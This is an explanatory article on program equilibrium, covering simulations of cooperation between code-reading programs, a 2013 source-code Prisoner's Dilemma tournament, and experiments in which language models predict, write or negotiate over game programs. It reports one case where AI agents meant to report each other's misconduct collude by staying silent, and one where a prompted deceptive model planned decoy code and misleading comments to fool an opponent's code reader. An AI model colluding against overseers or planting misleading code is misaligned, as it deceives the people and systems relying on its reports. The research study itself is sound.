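| **Full cooperation** | Submit DUPOC | 1 | 2 |
| **Partial cooperation** | Submit CooperateBot with probability 1/2, OBot with 1/3 and EBot with 1/6 | 11/18 | 1.5 |
| **Full defection** | Submit DefectBot | 0 | 0 |

The partial-cooperation group contains only the equilibrium shown. In the full-cooperation group, designers may mix DUPOC with CooperateBot and TitForTatBot, since all three cooperate with one another. But each designer must choose DUPOC with probability at least 1/9 to deter the other designer from switching to a program that exploits CooperateBot and TitForTatBot.

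The 1/9 follows from the payoff table. DefectBot gets 3 against CooperateBot and nothing against TitForTatBot or DUPOC, so it would earn more than 2 if the probability of CooperateBot were above 2/3. OBot gets 2 against CooperateBot, 3 against TitForTatBot and nothing against DUPOC. If the probability of CooperateBot is 2/3, OBot earns more than 2 unless the probability of TitForTatBot is at most 2/9, which leaves at least 1/9 for DUPOC. Choosing CooperateBot less often raises this minimum.

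### Which equilibrium a population reaches

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, so Duclaux and colleagues also simulated how a population of programs might change over time. They used *replicator dynamics*, in which programs meet at random and a program's share grows when it earns more than the average. If *x* is a program's share, it changes at the rate

*x* × (the program's average payoff − the population's average payoff).

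All 1,000 simulations started from random mixtures of the eight programs and ended in full cooperation. DUPOC survived in every run, with a final share of at least 15%. In 955 runs, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot survived alongside it, and in 8 runs DUPOC was the only survivor.

DUPOC can spread even among defectors, for the same reason that CliqueBot could in Howard's tournament. Its share grows very slowly at first because DUPOCs seldom meet each other while they are rare.

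The result depends somewhat on which programs are present. Duclaux and colleagues added two "troll" programs, including DupocTrollBot, which cooperates with every program except DUPOC. DefectBot scores 3 against DupocTrollBot, while DUPOC scores 0. With the trolls present, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation, and most of the others were still defecting when the simulation ended. When they also added CIMCIC and DIMDID, every population cooperated again. This happened because CIMCIC cooperates with the same programs as DUPOC among the original eight, but DupocTrollBot cooperates with CIMCIC.

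The convention for undecided matches matters about as much. With the original eight programs, 95.9% of populations reach full cooperation if DUPOC does find its proofs about DBot and EBot.

### Reducing transparency

Duclaux and colleagues then blurred what the programs could see. Each program received a belief that favoured programs similar to its actual opponent. In one version, the distance *d* between two programs is the number of opponents, out of eight, against which they act differently. DUPOC and TitForTatBot, for example, act differently against OBot and CUPOD, so their distance is 2. If the opponent is program *i*, the probability that the belief assigns to program *j* is proportional to

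exp(−*d*(*i*, *j*)/T),

where a larger T makes the belief vaguer. With T = 1, a program that faces DUPOC thinks there is a 67% chance that it faces DUPOC, and a 9% chance each for TitForTatBot, OBot and CUPOD. The other four programs share the remaining 6% or so.

To act on such a belief, a program designed for a known opponent works out what it would do against each possible opponent and adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with. It cooperates if the total reaches a set level, called its *caution*. DUPOC would cooperate with DUPOC, TitForTatBot and CooperateBot, whose probabilities in the example add up to about 0.77. Two DUPOCs would therefore cooperate at a caution of 0.7 and defect at 0.8.

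DUPOC becomes exploitable under this rule. If it has no information about its opponent, it assigns each of the eight programs a probability of 1/8, and it would cooperate with three of them. With a caution of 0.2, it then cooperates with everyone, including DefectBot.

To compare different kinds of signals, the researchers measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes on average. It ranges from 0, when the signal gives no information about which opponent the program faces, to 1, when the signal identifies the opponent exactly.

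At a caution of 0.8, full cooperation appears abruptly as transparency rises. At a transparency of 0.47, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome and every simulated population ends there, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium exists and every population reaches it. The programs still have fairly little information at that point. On average, they are as uncertain as if they faced one of about three equally likely opponents.

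More cautious programs need more transparency for full cooperation to be an equilibrium. The table shows the lowest tested transparency at which it is one. It also includes a second version of the experiment, in which the distance between two programs depends on how many edits would turn one's code into the other's.

| Caution | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Signals based on behaviour** | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 1 |
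| **Signals based on code** | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 1 |

In both versions, every simulated population cooperates fully at or above the threshold. Below it, populations end in mutual defection except in three narrow ranges in the behavioural version, where the population keeps cycling among four programs and both players cooperate about 20% of the time.

The low-transparency results also show that undetectable deviations aren't the only obstacle to cooperation. In the behavioural version, different programs produce different beliefs whenever transparency is above zero, so every deviation is detectable. Mutual defection can still be the only equilibrium outcome, because a detectable change may be too small to alter the other program's action.

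### How far the results extend

Some of the abruptness comes from the experiment's design, in which all the programs are equally cautious and each switches between defection and cooperation at an exact point. A population with varied levels of caution might change more gradually. The thresholds also depend on the eight programs that Duclaux and colleagues chose, since both the beliefs and the measure of transparency are defined over that set. A threshold of 0.48 is therefore weak evidence of how much two real institutions should disclose.

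The convention for undecided matches has a larger effect here than under full transparency. If DUPOC finds the proofs in question, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold. At higher levels of caution, fully cooperative equilibria also appear at some low levels of transparency, disappear as transparency increases, and return when it increases further. Duclaux and colleagues don't claim that more transparency always supports more cooperation. It lets programs detect more deviations, but it also changes the information they act on.

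Duclaux and colleagues also allow that cooperation may be unwelcome. If two AI agents are supposed to report each other's misconduct and both stay silent, they are cooperating at the expense of the people who rely on the reports, much as shops with price-matching guarantees do at the expense of their customers. The researchers call this collusion and suggest that designers of such arrangements should control how much the agents can learn about each other.

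## Tournaments and experiments with language models, 2013 to 2026

Duclaux and colleagues themselves chose the programs in their simulated populations. When people write programs for a contest, many submit crude ones, and some of the clever ones break. Researchers now also ask language models to write the programs, or to propose mediators and contracts for one another.

### Twenty-one programs in 2013

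In 2013, Alex Mennen ran a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament on the forum LessWrong in which each program received its opponent's source code. Entrants wrote in Scheme, a language that makes it easy to run another program's source code. Each program played every other program once and had ten seconds to return C (cooperate) or D (defect). The entrant with the highest total score won half a bitcoin.

According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, the top three of the 21 entries ignored their opponent's code and acted at random. Margaret Sy won with 39 points using a program that defected 80% of the time, and the next two programs chose between cooperating and defecting with equal probability.

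Luck explains much of this. Three people submitted CooperateBot, and their identical programs scored 24, 28 and 26. A reader then ran the tournament another 100 times, which changed the order:

| Entrant | What the program did | Original score | Average of 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Quinn** | Cooperated only with the CooperateBots | 33 | 37.1 |
| **selbram** | Defected against everyone in the original run | 34 | 36.2 |
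| **Margaret Sy** | Defected 80% of the time | 39 | 35.0 |
| **BloodyShrimp** | Simulated its opponents | 34 | 34.4 |
| **THE BLACK KNIGHT** | Tossed a fair coin | 36 | 32.5 |
| **rpglover64** | Tossed a fair coin | 38 | 32.0 |
| **Three entrants** | Always cooperated | 24 to 28 | 26.1 |

Quinn's program did best on average by fooling programs that simulated their opponents. The contest rules included a sample entry that cooperated with any program that would cooperate with a CooperateBot. Quinn's program passed this test and then defected against the program testing it. Duclaux and colleagues warned about this weakness of testing.

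Quinn's program also waited nine seconds before defecting, so that a program that simulated it twice would run out of time. A program that ran out of time against a defector got 0 points instead of 1, while the defector got 1 either way. The delay earned Quinn no extra points but could take one from a rival, which helps when only the highest total wins a prize. Several entrants had protected their programs with timers.

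Other programs failed in more ordinary ways. One entrant wrote a relative of PrudentBot that crashed whenever it simulated a program that ran other programs. Another program searched its opponent's text for words such as "eval", the Scheme command for running code, and cooperated with DefectBot because it found none. A third entrant noticed that their program cooperated with DefectBot and defected against itself, but left it unchanged.

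Many entrants also prepared for opponents that did not enter. selbram wrote a program to cooperate with opponents that simulated it properly, and expected many of them. One person who submitted CooperateBot had first tested it against strategies from the forum discussion, and it did fairly well. The PrudentBot relative faced three CooperateBots, but its author had removed the check that would have exploited them, for fear of losing other partners.

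The tournament is weak evidence about program equilibrium because the entrants wrote their programs once, for unknown opponents, and many had little time or didn't know Scheme. But the tournament does show how easily designers overlook exploitability. All but two of the programs that cooperated with selbram's program would also have always cooperated with a simple DefectBot.

Which strategy wins also depends on the other entries, even when no strategy can read another's code. Tit for tat came first in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A 2025 preprint describes a larger tournament, with more than 250 strategies, in which tit for tat didn't win. The highest-placed strategy from Axelrod's second tournament came 16th, and almost all of those above it had been trained by trial and error on a computer.

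Later contests have tried to make it easier to write programs whose source code is visible to their opponents. *Who will win the second installment of the Manifold iterated prisoner's dilemma* gives the rules of one on the prediction-market site Manifold. Programs played a repeated game and could use a ready-made function to simulate their opponent, but were limited to 300 characters.

### Can a language model predict a program?

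Readable rules help a player only if it can work out what they imply. In the theorems about DUPOC and CUPOD, a proof search does this, but the search may be far too long to run. A language model can attempt it in seconds, but its answer isn't guaranteed to be right.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, measured how often language models correctly predict what a program will do. They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public Python library and asked the models whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They then ran the programs to check the answers.

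OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 87.6% correct. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 reached about 85% when the prompt told them to reason step by step. This instruction greatly helped weaker models, raising Mistral Small from 40% to 80%. All the models were worse at predicting programs that act at random.

The models might have recognised famous strategies by name, so the researchers removed the comments and replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. o4-mini still got 84.2% right. This makes it unlikely that the models relied mainly on names or comments, but they could still have recognised the structure of a program they had seen in training.

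Such accuracy would be enough to support cooperation in a simple model. Suppose each player reads the other's intention correctly with probability *a* and cooperates only with players it takes for cooperators. On the payoffs used here, a cooperator averages 3*a* − 1 and a defector 3(1 − *a*), so cooperation has the higher payoff when *a* is above 2/3. At 88% accuracy, a cooperator would average 1.64 and a defector 0.36.

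Models might not be this accurate in a program game, however. The opponent's action in the test is fixed, so the model never has to predict a program that is itself analysing another program. That circularity misled most of the computer scientists polled about DUPOC. It is also easier to score well on yes-or-no questions, since always giving the more common answer scores at least 50%.

### Programs that language models write

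Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had models write programs for two games, a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, a red player and a blue player move around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, that other player loses 2 points.

Each match had ten stages. At every stage, the model Kimi K2 wrote a plan in English for each player and turned it into a Python program, and the two programs then played the game. From the second stage on, the model could read the opponent's previous program before writing a new one. Each program also received the other's current code when it ran.

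The prompts created three types of player, all instructed to maximise their score. One was to do so as cooperatively as possible, another could mislead its opponent where this helped, and the third had no instruction about cooperation or deception. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often a model would choose to cooperate or deceive without these prompts.

Another model, GPT-4o, classified how each new program responded to the opponent's previous one. Only 9.9% of the programs showed no clear response. The cooperative players mostly wrote defences, while the deceptive players tried to exploit opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints often. Players of every type generally scored best against cooperative opponents. The other two types exploited the cooperative players only moderately, and deception brought no large advantage.

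One deceptive player in the Coin Game noticed that its opponent always followed the same simple rule, and planned a program that would predict the opponent's next move and choose the best reply. It also planned to add a decoy function and comments describing the program as a slightly improved version of that rule. The finished program predicted the opponent's move but contained neither the decoy nor the comments. Misleading comments might fool a language model that reads the code, though a proof search would ignore them.

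The programs used their opponents' code most at the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler, and many turned into versions of tit for tat. In effect, the models read the code between stages and then wrote programs for an ordinary repeated game. This makes it hard to say how much of the cooperation came from readable code, because tit for tat works without it and the models' training data surely included that strategy.

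Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then let the share of each type grow or shrink with its payoff. In the Coin Game, the players with no special instruction took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type. The researchers describe these results as approximate program equilibria, but the calculation compares only three prompts, not every program a designer could submit.

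A smaller experiment is more relevant to CliqueBot's sensitivity to wording. DeepSeek-V3 wrote pairs of programs meant to cooperate with similar opponents, without coordinating their wording. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated on 85.5% of moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again 305 times out of 306.

Programs therefore don't have to be exact copies to cooperate, at least when the same model writes both. But the prompt also recommended starting cooperatively and falling back on something like tit for tat, so the programs might have cooperated without comparing any code. Since they played only each other, it's also unclear whether a defector could exploit them.

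*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) independently proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of other players' code and credits Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner with publishing the idea first. It improves the programs through written feedback instead of relying mainly on a model's response to a prompt.

### Mediators and contracts by vote

Language models can also write the rules of a shared institution. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supporting cooperation: repeating the game with the same partner, showing players their partners' records, delegating to a mediator, and signing contracts for payments between players.

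They used four games. Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma, these were:

- a public goods game, in which three players decide whether to contribute to a fund that grows by half and is shared equally
- the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two sellers pick a price from $2 to $5 and each gains by slightly undercutting the other
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns.

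Tewolde and colleagues had six models play in every combination and ran each combination three times, for a total of more than 50,000 decisions. They told each model to maximise its own points. The prompts left out the names of the games and used neutral labels for the actions.

When the game used a mediator or a contract, each player first proposed one. The players then voted for all the proposals they approved of and played under the winner. Players could still refuse to delegate to the mediator, and a contract took effect only if everyone accepted it.

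Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of the four arrangements can support full cooperation in equilibrium if the repeated games are likely enough to continue and players with changing partners see sufficiently complete records. In practice, the arrangements differed greatly. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the players achieved, where 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which the more successful models became more common.

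| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust | All four | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No arrangement** | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 2% |
| **Repetition** | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% | 99% |
| **Partner's record** | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% | – |
| **Record including past partners** | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% | – |
| **Mediator** | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 69% | 100% |
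| **Contract** | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% | 100% |

Without any arrangement, the newer models almost always defected, as standard theory predicts. Only the oldest, GPT-4o, often cooperated, and selection drove it out.

Theory and the models' behaviour differ most on reputation. The models changed partners every round and could see what a new partner had done in the previous three rounds. They did worse when they could also see whom that partner had been facing, though in theory this should help, because a defection might have been a deserved punishment. They cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they also cooperated more when further rounds were less likely, though this should weaken the incentive to build a reputation.

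A good reputation can provably sustain cooperation, but the models didn't find the strategies that would do it. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that this is because the models handle long histories badly.

The mediator experiments test the claim that delegating weakly dominates defecting. The Gemini models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 mostly delegated, but GPT-4o and a small Qwen model often did not. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was the dominant choice but still randomised to "stay unpredictable". Some of the proposed mediators also failed to make universal delegation an equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game, 80 to 89% of them succeeded, and the rate was lower in the other two games.

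Contracts did better among mixed groups because players accepted the winning contract more reliably and because a good contract made cooperation the obvious choice. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did.

Contracts can also divide the gains very unevenly, because they move points from one player to another. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point each player gets when everyone defects. The Qwen model averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 each player gets when everyone cooperates. Both estimates are noisy, but Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. The equilibria in Tennenholtz's folk theorem can also give players unequal payoffs.

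The vote made the players' task easier because they didn't have to settle on the same contract by themselves. Tewolde and colleagues expected that players who saw all the proposals at once would struggle to choose the same one. In most settings, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70 to 90% of the time. Two institutions with no agreed voting procedure would first have to find another way to settle on the same contract.

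The experiment also guaranteed that mediators followed their published rules and that players paid what they owed. It therefore measures whether models can design and use a trustworthy institution, but not whether they would trust one that might be unreliable. The models did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, possibly because it appears often in their training data, although the experiment used neutral labels. Newer models have since replaced all six models tested, and the benchmark doesn't yet include games between programs that can read each other.

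### Choosing which institution to join

In other experiments, the researchers supply the institutions and the agents choose between them. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) uses a public goods game in which each agent starts a round with 20 tokens and joins one of two groups. Members of one group can pay to reward or punish each other after contributing, while the other group has no sanctions. Tewolde and colleagues cite this work as evidence that models trained to reason tend to free-ride, but in their own experiment newer models without such reasoning also defected.

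Giving agents a choice of institution tests whether they will accept one that can punish them in return for the cooperation it makes possible. People often do, as in a 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues, cited in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), where participants voluntarily moved to the group with sanctions. The 2026 paper's design for language-model agents adds managers, elections and a setting for how visible punishments are.

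Sanctions of this kind create a second dilemma. Everyone in the group benefits when someone punishes a free-rider, but the punisher gives up some of its own payoff, so each member would rather someone else did it. A mediator's published rule avoids this problem because the mediator itself responds to any player who stays out, so no player has to volunteer. An agent that joins a group with sanctions knows what the members are allowed to do but has to guess whether they will do it.
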